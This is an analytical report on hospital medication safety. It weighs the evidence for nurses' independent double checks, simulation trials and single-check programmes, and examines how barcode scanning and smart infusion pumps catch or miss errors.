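ISMP defends double checks, but not policies like the Sydney hospital's. It advises against requiring them for every high-alert drug or every child, because staff who must do too many checks do them badly. It recommends them only for a few dangerous drugs and steps, such as opioids, insulin, heparin and chemotherapy given into a vein, and only after a hospital has considered stronger safeguards, such as computer alerts that staff cannot override.

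A hospital should also ask what each check is meant to catch. ISMP gives the example of a cancer patient's body surface area, which staff use to set the dose. The prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists may each calculate or check it, while nobody checks whether the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Using one of those checks for the treatment schedule would do more good than adding another check of the body surface area.

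Seven weeks after the Koyama review came out, ISMP published a rebuttal titled *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. ISMP objected that most of the 13 studies were weak, that six had measured only compliance, and that more than half covered all kinds of drugs instead of a selected few. These are good reasons not to conclude either that double checks fail or that they work, and the reviewers had pointed out much of this themselves.

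ISMP's strongest claim is that all seven studies of effectiveness found fewer errors with a double check. At least two of those studies offer weak support. Koyama and colleagues report that in a study of 12 rural American hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient when nurses double-checked, compared with 16 of 23 when they did not. An Australian hospital compared seven months of each method and recorded nine errors in all. Koyama and colleagues attribute four to double checks and five to single checks, but Alsulami and colleagues reverse the figures. Either way, a difference of one error is too small to favour either method.

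ISMP and the reviewers also interpret the simulation differently. Every pair in the double-check group noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with 54% in the single-check group. ISMP counts this as a success, but the reviewers stress that the interval for this result only just reaches 1, the value for no effect, and that the two groups handled different drugs.

Koyama and colleagues also argue that even a large fall in administration errors might prevent little injury, because only about 1% to 4% of them injure anyone. ISMP replies that this average covers all drugs, while it recommends double checks only for those most likely to cause catastrophic harm. This is a sound objection to using the average, but ISMP had no measurements of the harm prevented either.

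ISMP had written that there was enough evidence to call independent double checks worth the effort if hospitals used them judiciously. The Sydney researchers disagreed when they published their own results. They called for a large randomised trial in several hospitals to measure costs as well as errors and to test alternatives, such as having one nurse check each step twice.

Their results show that writing independence into a policy is not enough to produce it. They do not refute ISMP's position, because the hospital required checks on most drugs and its nurses primed each other, both of which ISMP warns against. ISMP could argue that nurses would do the checks properly if they had to do a tenth as many, but no one in Sydney tried this.

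### Where the 95% figure comes from

ISMP bases much of its confidence in independent checks on the claim that they catch up to 95% of errors. David U's *Double-Checking* (2003), a column in a Canadian pharmacy journal, reprints a March 2003 ISMP article that makes the broader claim that people find about 95% of all mistakes when they check the work of others. The article cites two sources, both about pharmacies. One is a 2001 technical report by Anthony Grasha, a psychologist at the University of Cincinnati, and his colleagues. The other is a paper by Campbell and Facchinetti on using charts to monitor dispensing and checking errors.

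Pharmacy Times' *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (2003) reports that the 95% figure came from tests in which researchers planted artificial errors in simulated pharmacy orders and medication carts. The people who checked them found 93% to 97% of the errors. Pharmacy Times' *Mental Errors in the Pharmacy* (2002), a summary of Grasha's research, instead gives the 95% figure for pharmacists who rechecked their own work, with each check finding 95% of the errors that the previous one had missed. It also reports that this self-monitoring reduced errors by only 21% overall.

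Neither version involves a nurse at a bedside. Alsulami and colleagues note that pharmacy staff often leave finished items in a separate area for someone else to check later. This makes it easier for the second person to work without hearing the first person's answer. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, which have already slipped past the person who made them.

ISMP credits Campbell and Facchinetti's double check with cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. In the 2003 article, the same 0.25% is the product of a 5% dispensing error rate and a 5% miss rate, so ISMP's figure may be a calculation rather than a count of errors.

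ISMP's own list of supporting studies contains much lower numbers.

| Setting | What the second person was checking | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Dispensed drugs | 95% |
| Pharmacy simulation | Carts and orders with planted errors | 95% |
| Anaesthesia | Drugs given during operations | 58% |
| Nurses in a chemotherapy simulation | Patient's identity, with no prompt on the checklist | 15% |
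| The same simulation | Patient's identity, with a prompt | 80% |
| Nurses in an emergency simulation | A dose that was wrong for the patient's weight | 33% |
| The same simulation | The wrong vial | 100% |

Nurses' detection rate ranges from 15% to 100%, depending on the error and whether they were prompted to look for it. The "up to 95%" figure comes from pharmacy results, and a hospital that applies it to its wards will greatly overestimate how many errors double checks catch. In Sydney, where nearly all the checks were primed, they caught about one error in seven on the most favourable reading.

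The 2003 article that popularised the figure opens with a double check that failed. A pharmacist correctly worked out that an infant needed 0.068 millilitres of interferon, a drug that acts on the immune system, but typed 0.68 into the computer. A second pharmacist repeated the calculation and also got 0.068. Because he expected to see that number on the screen, he misread 0.68 as 0.068 and let a tenfold overdose through.

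## Trials of one nurse against two, and a unit that dropped the second check

The Sydney researchers could not test independent double checks, because only 1% of the checks they watched were independent. In a simulation, researchers can tell nurses how to check, plant a known number of errors in the drugs or the orders, and count how many the nurses find. But nurses who know they are in a study are probably more alert than they would be at the end of a night shift.

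### Two planted errors and 43 pairs of nurses

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treating a simulated adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers randomly assigned 21 pairs to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, and 22 to give midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse had to check. They planted two errors, a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug.

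| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for the weight | 9% (2 of 22 pairs) | 33% (7 of 21 pairs) | 5.0 (0.90–27.74) |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0–408.5) |

Most pairs in both groups missed the dose error (34 of 43 overall, including 14 of the 21 that double-checked). Nurses could find the wrong vial by reading the label, but to find the dose error they had to work out the dose from the patient's weight.

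If each nurse had a 9% chance of catching the dose error, two working independently would catch it about 17% of the time. The double-checking pairs did better than that, although with only 21 pairs the difference could be chance. The drug could also explain it because, as Koyama and colleagues point out, nurses may take more care with insulin than with midazolam whatever the policy requires. Four of the 22 pairs in the single-check group chose to double-check anyway, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

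The wrong-vial result, 100% against 54%, probably comes from only about 24 of the 43 pairs, because the published odds ratio and interval match 11 of 11 pairs against 7 of 13. If all 43 pairs had counted, a difference that large would have been clearly statistically significant.

ISMP acknowledges that a more experienced second nurse sometimes dissuaded an inexperienced colleague from acting on a suspected error. The formula for joint misses doesn't account for this, because it assumes that an error is caught once either checker notices it.

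### The same nurses, alone and in pairs

Johanna Westbrook, who led the Sydney study, and her colleagues published a larger simulation in March 2026. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour sessions, each with two nurses. Every nurse checked some sets of medication alone and others in an independent double check, in which each nurse separately checked the five rights. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medication, so a difference between the methods is unlikely to come from the drugs, whereas in the 2018 trial it could have.

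The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect a planted error, about 16 per session. The table shows the share of these errors they caught, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column is calculated from the single-check rates and is not a result of the trial.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Predicted if fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% (60.9–71.4) | 77.7% (72.9–81.9) | 89% (85–92) |
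| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% (56.5–69.4) | 82.5% (77.0–86.8) | 86% (81–91) |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% (63.6–80.7) | 67.0% (57.3–75.4) | 93% (87–96) |

Out of every 100 planted errors, a nurse working alone caught about 66 and a pair caught about 78. After adjustment, the researchers estimated that the detection rate was 11% higher in relative terms with double checks (interval 1% to 21%), down from 17% before adjustment. Double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medication (interval 2.1 to 7.8 minutes).

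The whole gain came from the experienced nurses, whose adjusted detection rate was 26% higher with a double check. For nurses with less than five years' experience, the adjusted rate was 2% lower with a double check (interval 14% lower to 11% higher). This difference is harder to dismiss than most subgroup results, which often turn out to be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the probability of so large a difference below 1% if both groups benefited equally.

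It is less clear why the experienced nurses gained so much. Alone, they caught fewer errors than the junior nurses, although the intervals overlap. Perhaps they rely more on habit when they work alone, and the double-check procedure made them go through each step.

### What full independence would have caught

If one nurse catches a share *p* of errors, two fully independent nurses should catch

1 − (1 − *p*)²

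With *p* at 66.3%, each nurse misses 33.7% and both miss 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11%, so the pair should catch 89%. The same calculation gives 86% for experienced nurses and 93% for early-career nurses.

The prediction relies on several assumptions:

- An error that one nurse has missed is no harder than average for the other.
- Each nurse works as well in a pair as alone.
- One nurse noticing an error is enough, and nobody talks a colleague out of it.
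- In the two experience groups, both members of a pair belong to the same group. A mixed pair should catch 90%.

Overall, a second nurse raised the share of errors caught by 11 percentage points, about half the 22 predicted if the two nurses' misses were independent. If the first nurse in a pair missed as many errors as a nurse working alone, the second missed 66% of the remaining errors, compared with the 34% that nurses ordinarily miss. The two nurses tended to miss the same errors even though they checked separately, as one would expect if some of the planted errors were hard for everybody.

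Experienced nurses came much closer, gaining 19 of the predicted 23 points. The intervals overlap enough that their checks may have been almost fully independent.

Hard errors can't explain why early-career nurses missed 33% of errors in pairs but 27% alone. If both nurses in a pair missed exactly the same errors, the second would catch nothing the first had missed, and the pair would also miss 27%. The extra six points could be due to chance, since the interval includes no difference. Otherwise, the nurses must have worked less well in pairs than alone, or dropped suspicions that one of them would have acted on.

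A smaller simulation at a British children's hospital had a different result. Its 21 nurses caught 49 of 76 planted problems (64%) when they checked alone and 37 of 42 (88%) when they checked with a colleague. If the two checks were fully independent, pairs should catch 87%. Pairs had only 42 chances to catch a problem, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. This is weak evidence that pairs can do as well as two fully independent checks, but it counts against the idea that they always fall far short.

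Trials with planted errors may also underestimate how much a second nurse helps. ISMP distinguishes errors with an outside cause, such as a confusing label, from one person's random slip, such as a miscalculated dose. A colleague in the same surroundings can easily misread the same label but will rarely make the same slip. An error planted by researchers resembles the confusing label because both nurses face it. In the British simulation, the nurses also made five preparation or administration errors of their own, four of them when working alone. That fits ISMP's distinction, but five errors are too few to support a conclusion.

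None of these simulations compared independent checks with primed ones. Westbrook and her colleagues measured what a second, independent nurse adds to one nurse, but not how much the pair would have lost if the first nurse had announced the answer. The 11-point gain can't be compared directly with the lack of a clear benefit from Sydney's primed checks, because the two studies counted different errors in different conditions.

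### How much less the first nurse found

To look for social loafing, the researchers compared each nurse's detection rate when checking alone with the same nurse's rate as the first checker in a double check. In both roles the nurse checks before anyone else has answered, so anchoring and deference to a colleague's result cannot affect the comparison. The main difference is that the first checker knows somebody will check again.

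Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first of two. If the 26% is a relative difference, like the trial's other comparisons, they detected 73% of errors alone and about 58% when they knew a colleague would check after them.

This measures the nurses' results, from which their effort can only be inferred, whereas the experiments on monitoring automation counted people's cross-checks directly. A nurse who goes first might also do worse for other reasons, such as feeling hurried by a waiting colleague. Still, the drop is large, and it appeared in a simulation, where nurses had good reason to try hard.

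Reduced effort accounts for only part of the early-career shortfall. If the first nurse catches 58% of errors and the second works independently at the full 73%, together they should catch 89%, only four points below the original prediction. If the second nurse also slackened to 58%, they should still catch 82%. The pairs caught 67%, so the second nurse picked up only about a fifth of the errors the first had missed. Most of the loss therefore came from second nurses missing the same errors, or from pairs not acting on errors that one of them had spotted, and telling first checkers to try harder would not have fixed that.

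### A children's unit stops requiring the second nurse

Over five years, staff at Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Grand Rapids, Michigan, ran at least four projects to get nurses to follow the rules on independent double checks, without any appreciable change in medication errors. After another error in the children's intensive care unit in summer 2019, a team set out to strengthen the check but ended up proposing to drop it. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) explains the reasoning. Engineers developed the theory of backup for purely technical systems, where a pump works no differently because there is a spare. People are less careful when they have a backup, so some of the errors a second nurse catches may be ones the first would not have made alone.

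The unit had another reason to drop the second check, because it delayed treatment. When a nurse scanned a drug on the double-check list, the computer screen locked until a second nurse signed. Finding that nurse took 7.5 minutes on average, with a range of 2 to 32 minutes. Meanwhile, the child waited for the drug and the first nurse could not use the computer. Documenting the check took another five to eight minutes.

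The team explained the evidence to staff and then returned most of these drugs to a single check. Nurses could still ask a colleague when they had a question. The change did not cover chemotherapy or intravenous nutrition, which had different staffing and procedures. It also excluded children in cardiac intensive care.

*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used five measures to review 37,968 administrations of high-risk drugs to 4,417 children over 40 months.

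| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reported medication events | No significant difference (P = 0.49) |
| Deaths | No significant difference (P = 0.88) |
| Length of stay | No significant difference (P = 0.48) |
| Nurses in favour of single checks | Rose from 59% to 94% |
| Time for each check | 9.7 minutes double, 1.94 minutes single |

The time savings are convincing, but the safety results are harder to interpret because the main measure counts only errors that staff noticed and chose to report. Konwinski and colleagues (2021) give the reported error rate for drugs on the double-check list as 1.21% before the change, while the Sydney observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses where policy required a check. Differences in the two hospitals' definitions and equipment explain some of this sixtyfold gap, but much of the rest is probably unreported errors.

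An undercount would matter less if staff reported the same share of errors before and after the change. But that share could fall without the second nurse, who might have noticed and reported some errors. Suppose that 100 errors a year reach patients under double checks and staff report 10 of them. If 130 reach patients under single checks and staff report only 7%, reports fall to about nine even though errors have risen by 30%. There is no evidence that this happened in Michigan, but no one could have detected it from the reports.

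Deaths and length of stay do not depend on anyone filing a report, but they are insensitive measures of medication error, since most errors cause no injury and very ill children die or stay in hospital for many other reasons. The results make a large rise in serious harm unlikely, though they would not reveal a modest rise in errors.

The study also compared one period with another, without a similar unit that kept double checks for comparison. The first year of single checks overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed which children the unit admitted and how many nurses it had. The 2021 article reported that the error rate fell to 0.78% during that first year, and its summary called single checks safer. The later report covered the full 40 months and found no significant difference, which is a reason to give the early fall little weight.

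Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024), a commentary on the study, says that by the time the unit dropped the second check, computers were probably calculating the doses and barcode scanners were doing the equivalent of a double check, so a check remained in place without the second nurse. This explanation would limit how far other hospitals can rely on the study, because a ward without scanners would be taking a bigger risk. The commentary also suggests that the locked screen may have contributed to errors. If so, removing the lock helped, and the unit could have done that while keeping the second check.

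It is also unclear whether the checks the unit dropped were independent. Its policy called for independent checks, but four projects to improve compliance failed, which suggests that nurses often did something else. The study is therefore better evidence about dropping double checks as busy nurses do them than about dropping checks done according to the policy.

### The campaign against mandatory checks

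In May 2026, two months after publishing the simulation, Westbrook called for hospitals to end mandatory double checks (*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, 2026). She argues that the checks became standard without proper testing, that two reviews found little reliable evidence for them, and that neither the Sydney nor the Michigan data showed a safety benefit. She adds that the checks take nurses away from other patients and delay urgent drugs. She would let nurses decide when they need a colleague, and she and her partners have formed a coalition to bring about this change.

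In describing her own simulation, she writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone, but she never mentions that pairs caught 77.7% of errors and single nurses 66.3%. A reader of the article would reasonably conclude that two nurses find fewer errors than one, the opposite of the trial's main result. The 10% figure probably compares nurses checking alone with the same nurses as first checkers. If so, the first nurse in a pair caught about 60% of errors, and the second caught enough of the rest to bring the total to 78%. The first nurse's lower detection rate reduced the benefit of the second check but did not cancel it.

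She does report the split by experience, including the gain for experienced nurses. The published paper is also more cautious than the article, concluding that independent double checks may be unsuitable as a universal strategy. ISMP agrees. Whether hospitals should require them for a short list of the most dangerous drugs is still in dispute. Catching an extra 11 errors in every 100 could well be worth five minutes when the drug is intravenous heparin.

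Westbrook's better argument is that independent double checks are not practical on a busy ward. Nurses in the simulation overwhelmingly told the researchers so, and the Sydney observers had hardly ever seen one. A hospital that requires them for most drugs will get primed checks instead, for which the evidence of benefit is much weaker. This is a strong argument against the policies that many children's hospitals now have, but a weaker one against a requirement limited to a few drugs.

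Results from Sydney give some support to letting nurses decide when to ask for a second check, since optional checks were associated with fewer errors. But the nurses who most often asked for one had less than two years' experience, and in the simulation, early-career nurses gained nothing from a second checker. The two findings are compatible if a colleague helps more with a specific doubt than with a routine check. If it doesn't work that way, the nurses most likely to ask for a second check will be the ones who benefit least from it.

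The cost figures need correcting too. Westbrook cites the Sydney study for about 300 hours of nursing time a day and 4.5 million Australian dollars a year at one children's hospital, but the study reports 133 hours and 2.7 million dollars.

Hospitals are already acting on this argument. Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* announces a grant of A$5 million for Westbrook to lead Safe-Check, a programme that will replace double checks with a strengthened single check in 10 hospitals. The university expects it to free more than 500,000 nursing hours a year, or about 137 hours per hospital per day, which is close to the Sydney paper's estimate. The university also says the change is safe for children. The Michigan study comes closest to supporting that claim, but it could have missed a moderate rise in errors.

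In *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to end routine double checks in six services at three English hospital trusts, excluding cancer and blood-disease wards. The hospitals will remove the computer's requirement for a second signature and make a single check the default. New and temporary staff can use a "supported single check", in which one nurse does all the checking but discusses a particular difficulty, such as a complex calculation, with a colleague.

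Research nurses will watch 30 to 90 doses per ward before the change and the same number afterwards, then compare what they saw with the patients' charts. This avoids relying on staff to report their own errors. However, the person who watches a dose may also review the chart and, unlike the reviewer in Sydney, will know what kind of check the dose had.

The first stage will establish only whether the plan is practical. If it is, the researchers intend to run a randomised non-inferiority trial, which tests whether single checks are worse than double checks by more than a margin fixed in advance. An ordinary comparison that finds no significant difference, like the one in Michigan, may have been too small or too crude to detect one. A non-inferiority trial has to rule out a rise in errors larger than the margin, so it needs many observations. If 10% of doses contained an error and the largest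 acceptable rise were two percentage points, the researchers would need to watch about 3,500 doses in each group, and more to allow for nurses on the same ward working in similar ways.

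## Barcode scanners and smart infusion pumps beside the nurse's check

A hospital that stops requiring a second nurse's check depends more on its computers. In 2013, the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. The wrong order got through dose alerts, a pharmacist's review, a dispensing robot and barcode scanning at the bedside. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and built a book about computers in medicine around the case.

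### How a wrong unit reached the bedside

The boy had a rare genetic disease and came in for a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. At home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. In *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, Salber traces the overdose to a correction. The pharmacist asked the resident, the junior doctor who had ordered the drug, to change the dose to 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, but the screen kept the unit from the previous entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the computer multiplied the dose by the boy's weight. The order was therefore for one tablet per kilogram, which implies that he weighed about 38.5 kilograms.

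A resident dismissed a computer warning of an overdose, and a pharmacist dismissed a second warning. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter notes that UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and its pharmacists received 160,000. He wants hospitals to remove any alert that people always dismiss, because each useless alert makes people less likely to read the next one.

The pharmacist had another reason to miss the error, because the screen showed 160, the number the pharmacist had just asked for. According to *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015), Wachter believes that the staff saw the number they expected and overlooked the unit. He added that a handwritten order would simply have given the number of tablets.

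A $7 million robot then packed the tablets. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says that a technician pouring tablets from a jar would probably have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on.

The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward and thought the dose was strange. She considered asking the head nurse but decided against it because the head nurse was busy, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she expected the barcode scan to show whether the dose was right. When she scanned the first tablet, the computer indicated that 38 more were needed. The boy swallowed them all, had a major seizure and spent about an extra week in intensive care, but he survived.

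| Step | What it compared | With what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts to the resident and the pharmacist | The ordered dose | A dose limit for the drug | Correct warnings, both dismissed |
| Pharmacist's review | The number on the screen | The number the pharmacist had asked for | A match, with the unit overlooked |
| Dispensing robot | Nothing | Nothing | Packed the tablets as ordered |
| Nurse's own judgement | The pile of tablets | Doses she had seen before | Doubt, which she set aside |
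| Bedside scan | The tablets and the wristband | The order | A match |

The alerts and the nurse's judgement were the only checks against something other than what the staff had ordered or meant to order, and both exposed the error. The scan then gave the nurse a reason to drop her doubt. Wachter told Lean Blog that he didn't realise until he analysed the case that a bedside scan exists to make sure the nurse carries out the order, whatever it is.

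A second nurse might not have caught the error either. If she had compared the tablets with the order, she would have counted 38½ and found that they matched, even if nobody had told her what to expect. She could have caught it only by asking what dose a boy of this weight should get. The Sydney hospital's policy includes that step, but a nurse who trusts the order can easily skip it.

Wachter says in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that patients are far safer with computers than without them.

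### What a barcode scan compares

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe the usual routine:

1. The nurse scans an identity badge to open the system.
2. The nurse collects the drugs and reads their labels against the electronic medication record.
3. The nurse scans the barcode on each drug, then the one on the patient's wristband.
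4. The computer looks for an order that fits both codes and the time of day.
5. If it finds none, it displays a warning or sounds an alarm. The nurse then either fixes the problem or overrides the warning and enters a reason.
6. The nurse gives the drug and records it.

A successful scan means the package in the nurse's hand matches an order for the patient wearing the wristband. This is a strong check against picking up the wrong box or going to the wrong bed. It is also independent of the nurse, as a colleague's check rarely is, because expectations about the label do not affect the scanner's reading.

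The scan cannot show whether the order is right, as the San Francisco case demonstrated. It also identifies only the package, not the amount taken from it. In the earlier insulin example, the nurse drew up 6 units instead of 4. The vial's barcode would have matched the order either way, because it identifies the insulin and its concentration. Koppel and colleagues describe a patient who should get 4 milligrams of morphine from a syringe that holds 10. The nurse has to change the record by hand to show the smaller dose, and the scan is the same however much the nurse injects.

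An infusion bag from the hospital pharmacy has a similar weakness. The computer reads the label, so if the pharmacy has put the wrong drug in the bag, the scan still matches. The bag may also have two barcodes, one from the manufacturer of the plain fluid and one from the pharmacy for the mixture, and the nurse may scan the wrong one.

AHRQ PSNet describes a fatal error of a kind scanning can catch. A doctor ordered 800 milligrams of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, for a woman in an emergency department. The nurse misread the order as 8,000 milligrams and gave that amount, and the patient died within minutes. The drug came in 250-milligram vials, so the right dose needed four vials and the wrong one needed 32. A system that required a scan of every vial and kept a running total would have warned the nurse at the fifth, but one that accepted a single scan for the drug would not have. A second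 nurse who worked out the dose from the order would also have found the error, because the order itself was correct.

### Fewer errors after scanning arrived

The best-known evidence for scanning comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Poon and colleagues watched nurses give 14,041 doses there, some on units with barcode scanning and some on units that did not yet have it (*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, 2010).

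| Measure | Without scanning | With scanning | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration errors other than timing | 11.5% | 6.8% | 41.4% lower |
| Potentially harmful errors other than timing | 3.1% | 1.6% | 50.8% lower |
| Errors in copying out orders | 6.1% | 0% | Eliminated |

Timing errors also fell, by 27.3%, though potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly. The other reductions are large, and they are based on errors recorded by observers on the wards, not on staff reports. According to a summary by one of the researchers in The Oncology Pharmacist, the study covered 35 adult units over nine months.

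The hospital did not assign units to scanning at random. It also introduced the scanners and the electronic medication record together, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. Copying errors, for instance, disappeared because the electronic record removed the need to copy out orders, and scanning played no part in that. More than half of the administration errors remained.

Even so, this evidence is better than any for a second nurse's check on a working ward. The Sydney study, which also used observers, found no clear benefit from required double checks. The two hospitals defined errors differently and treated different patients, so their figures can't be used to compare a scanner directly with a second nurse.

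### Barcodes on doorframes and belts

Nurses do not always scan the way the designers intended. Koppel and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed the scanners' records. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes for them.

Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorframes, clipboards or the scanner, or wore them on a belt ring. Others scanned one packet four times instead of scanning four packets once each, so the computer could not detect if one of the other packets held a different strength. When the computer cart did not fit through the door, nurses also left it in the corridor and scanned the patient where they could not see warnings on its screen. Some muted the alarms to avoid waking people.

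Scanning a spare wristband barcode defeats the check because the computer compares the record with a printout from the same record, and the two match no matter who is in the bed. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a case in which a drug label was too smudged to scan, so a nurse copied the drug's details from the ordering system and pasted them in. The computer then checked the order against itself. The result looks like agreement between two sources, as do two signatures when one nurse has told the other the answer.

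Koppel and colleagues also analysed one month of records from four of the hospitals, covering 307,698 doses. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the doses. They overrode the patient scan 4.2% of the times they gave someone drugs.

Most of these overrides were recorded as scanning problems, not as decisions to ignore a warning about a wrong drug. For 77% of the overridden doses, the recorded reason was an unspecified scanning failure, and for another 16% it was a missing or unreadable barcode. Missing or unreadable wristbands accounted for 60% of the patient overrides. These reasons may be unreliable, because hospitals told ISMP in 2026 that nurses often pick the first reason on the list, such as a broken scanner, which hides the real problem.

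Scanning had also changed how people checked. Some nurses stopped reading the label before they scanned and relied on the alarm to signal errors. Some hospitals' systems required a second nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, but nurses either overrode this step or got a colleague to confirm without looking at the drug. A hospital with such a system might believe it had three checks (the nurse, a colleague and the scanner) when it had only the scanner.

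The scanners in this study are now two decades old, but the workarounds persist. Patient Safety Solutions cites a 2021 observational study by Mulac and colleagues that found scanning problems were still widespread. In ISMP's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals*, 93 respondents described how far their hospitals followed the organisation's new guidance for 2026 and 2027.

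| ISMP recommendation | Fully in place | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take steps against scanning substitute barcodes | 53% | 42% | 5% |
| Have a procedure for barcodes that fail to scan | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| Review scanning data regularly | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| Cover the fluid manufacturer's barcode on bags the pharmacy has mixed | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| Have vendors make warning sounds and wording clear | 33% | 41% | 26% |

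These answers come from newsletter readers who chose to reply, and nearly three-quarters of them worked at hospitals with a medication safety officer, so other hospitals may well be doing worse. Some respondents said nurses could find images of barcodes online and scan those. Others said staff misunderstood the beep, which means only that the scanner has read the code, not that the drug is right.

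### What a smart pump compares

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate. A smart pump also has a drug library, a list of drugs with their concentrations, dosing units and limits for each type of ward. The nurse picks the ward type, the drug and the concentration, then enters the dose and, for many drugs, the patient's weight. The pump calculates the rate and compares the dose with the limits. According to American Nurse, the pump then accepts the setting, warns the nurse or does not run. A soft limit triggers a warning that the nurse can override, and a hard limit stops the infusion until the nurse changes the setting.

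Suppose an 80-kilogram patient should get 12 units of heparin per kilogram per hour, from a bag with 100 units in each millilitre. That is 960 units, or 9.6 millilitres, an hour. The pump's drug library has a soft limit of 20 units per kilogram per hour and a hard limit of 30 (both invented for this example).

| Nurse's entry | What the pump does | Heparin the patient would get |
|---|---|---|
| 120 instead of 12 | Refuses to run | None until the nurse corrects the entry |
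| 21 instead of 12 | Warns, but the nurse can continue | 75% too much |
| 18 instead of 12 | Accepts | 50% too much |
| Weight as 176, in pounds, instead of 80 kilograms | Accepts | 120% too much |

The pump accepts 18 because some other patients need that dose. In the last row, the dose per kilogram is still 12, so the pump gives no alert unless the library also limits the weight or the total rate. Confusion between pounds and kilograms is common, and ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* includes it among the problems that continue to cause fatal and harmful errors.

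A drug library and a barcode scan therefore catch different errors. The scan checks that the drug matches the patient's order, but not that the order makes sense. The library compares the dose with what is usual for patients on that kind of ward, whatever the order says. If the San Francisco resident had made her mistake with an infused drug, a hard limit could have stopped it at the bedside, even after two people had dismissed the alerts. But the library would not detect that a nurse had hung the wrong bag if the ordered drug was selected on the pump.

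The library also protects only the patients whose nurses use it. Most pumps let a nurse skip it and enter a rate in millilitres per hour. ISMP has attributed many pump errors to staff not using the dose-checking software, and it also warns about wrong library entries and overridden alerts. A 2025 review, *Intravenous smart pump usability in acute and critical care*, still describes high rates of medication errors, confusing screens and frequent workarounds.

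Drugs that nurses inject by hand bypass the pump. ISMP advises hospitals to use a pump with dose limits when an injection must be given too slowly for a nurse to push by hand, for example over five minutes. In the 2026 survey, 58% of respondents said their hospitals did this fully and 18% said they did not do it at all, often because adult wards had no syringe pumps.

### When the record programs the pump

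Newer pumps can receive their settings from the electronic record, which is called automatic programming, or autoprogramming. The nurse scans the patient, the bag and the pump, the record sends the ordered dose and rate, and the nurse confirms them and starts the infusion. Because the nurse no longer types the dose, autoprogramming prevents the error of typing 18 instead of 12, which the limits could not catch.

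Skog, Rafie and colleagues, in *The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations*, compared several hospitals before and after they linked their pumps to the record. Administration errors fell by 16%. Of the 149 administration and documentation errors sorted by type of programming, 115 occurred with manual programming and 34 with autoprogramming. For high-risk drugs, the counts were 21 and 4. These counts don't show which method is more error-prone, because that depends on how many infusions nurses programmed each way. If nurses had programmed three-quarters of the infusions by hand, manual programming would have been hardly more error-prone than autoprogramming. The 16% reduction is a more useful figure, though a modest one.

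*Integration of smart infusion pumps with electronic medical records* (Afaq, 2026) reports on six Texas hospitals that linked their pumps to medical records in late 2022. The data come from the pumps' logs from January 2021 to August 2024.

| Measure | Result after linking |
|---|---|
| Hard-limit alerts | 50.3% lower |
| Soft-limit alerts | 30.4% lower |
| Steps to program an infusion | 1.6 automatic, 3.3 manual |
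| Infusions that used the dose-checking software | 96.1% |
| Infusions that nurses autoprogrammed | 53.4% |
| The same for high-alert and specially restricted drugs | 68.3% |

The fall in alerts probably means that nurses made fewer gross typing errors, since a misplaced decimal point often exceeds a hard limit. Fewer false alerts would also help with the problem that Wachter describes. But the logs don't reveal errors that stayed within the limits, and nobody at these hospitals checked for them at the bedside. Nurses also still programmed nearly half of the infusions by hand after the hospitals had linked the pumps.

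With autoprogramming, the electronic record sends the rate to the pump, so a second nurse who compares the pump with the order is comparing a number with its own copy. The same comparison can reveal a typing error if the first nurse entered the rate by hand. Under autoprogramming, both nurses see the same figure on both screens and both sign, which makes this a shared check.

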